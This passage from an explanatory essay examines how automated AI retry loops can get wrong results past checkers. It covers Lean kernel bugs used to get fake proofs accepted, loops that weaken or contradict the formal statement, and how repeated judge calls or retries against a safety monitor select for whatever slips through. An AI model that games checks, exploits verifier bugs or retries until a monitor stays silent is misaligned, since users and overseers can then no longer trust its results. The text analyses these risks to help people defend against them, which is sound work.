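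The risk is greater if the model also writes the formal statement. A loop that rewrites both the statement and the proof until something passes will favour statements that are easier to prove than the one the user meant. The statement may even contain contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) lists contradictory assumptions among the tricks that can make an AI's proof look believable, but says such tricks have been rare. A person can reduce the risk by settling the statement before the loop starts, so that the loop can change only the proof. This takes an expert's time, but much less than reading the proof.

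Checkers have bugs too, and Lean's developers fixed two in the kernel within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug let a malicious program running alongside the kernel get any theorem accepted, but according to the release notes of Lean (2026), such a program already had simpler ways to do this. The bug didn't affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

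The second bug did get past comparator, according to the next release notes of Lean (2026). It was discovered after Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about number sequences, produced with AI assistance. The developers posted a fix one hour after receiving a report, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A separate checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used another Lean bug to get a fake proof of the theorem accepted.

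These bugs don't invalidate the large formal proofs, which anyone can check again with a repaired kernel. They matter most when the statement is false, because no valid proof exists and a loop with no retry limit can return only an exploit, as it does when tests contradict each other. Blind attempts would almost never hit such a bug, but AI helped to find both kernel bugs in July, so a capable model that keeps trying might find others. Running a second, independent checker makes such bugs harder to exploit and takes little besides computing time.

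### A budget for selection

With weaker checks, the number of chances matters more. Suppose a judge model accepts a particular wrong answer one time in four. If the scaffold asks three times and accepts the answer after any single approval, the chance of a false acceptance is

1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64

or 58 per cent. If it asks three times and requires a majority, the chance is 5/32, or 16 per cent. Both rules use up to three judgments, but only the first gives the wrong answer three separate chances.

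Lu gives a general rule for a limited number of selection calls, meaning decisions to accept or reject a candidate. Let δᵢ be a limit on the chance that call i accepts a bad candidate, whatever happened on earlier calls. The chance of any false acceptance in a run of M calls is then at most

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_M

The calls don't have to be independent, so the rule also covers feedback loops. Rejected candidates count toward M as well, since each was a chance to make a mistake.

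Meeting these limits can take many judgments. Suppose a programmer wants to judge 100 candidates with at most a 5 per cent risk of any false acceptance, and her judge accepts each bad candidate at most a third of the time. Lu's formula requires 137 independent judgments per candidate, or 13,700 in all. Asking the same model again doesn't help if it always misses the same fault. Reusing hidden tests can also violate the formula's assumptions, because earlier results may have shaped the new candidate. Lu's safer version therefore uses fresh test cases for every call.

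The rule applies to safety checks too: retrying until a safety monitor raises no alarm selects for whatever the monitor misses.

A simple cap on attempts takes much less work, but leaves more tasks unfinished. If the model is right one time in ten, a loop limited to two attempts returns nothing 78 per cent of the time, even if the tests accept every right answer and 2 per cent of wrong ones. The programmer then has to do the task herself or find a better model, though she at least finds out sooner if the agent can stop and flag the task.
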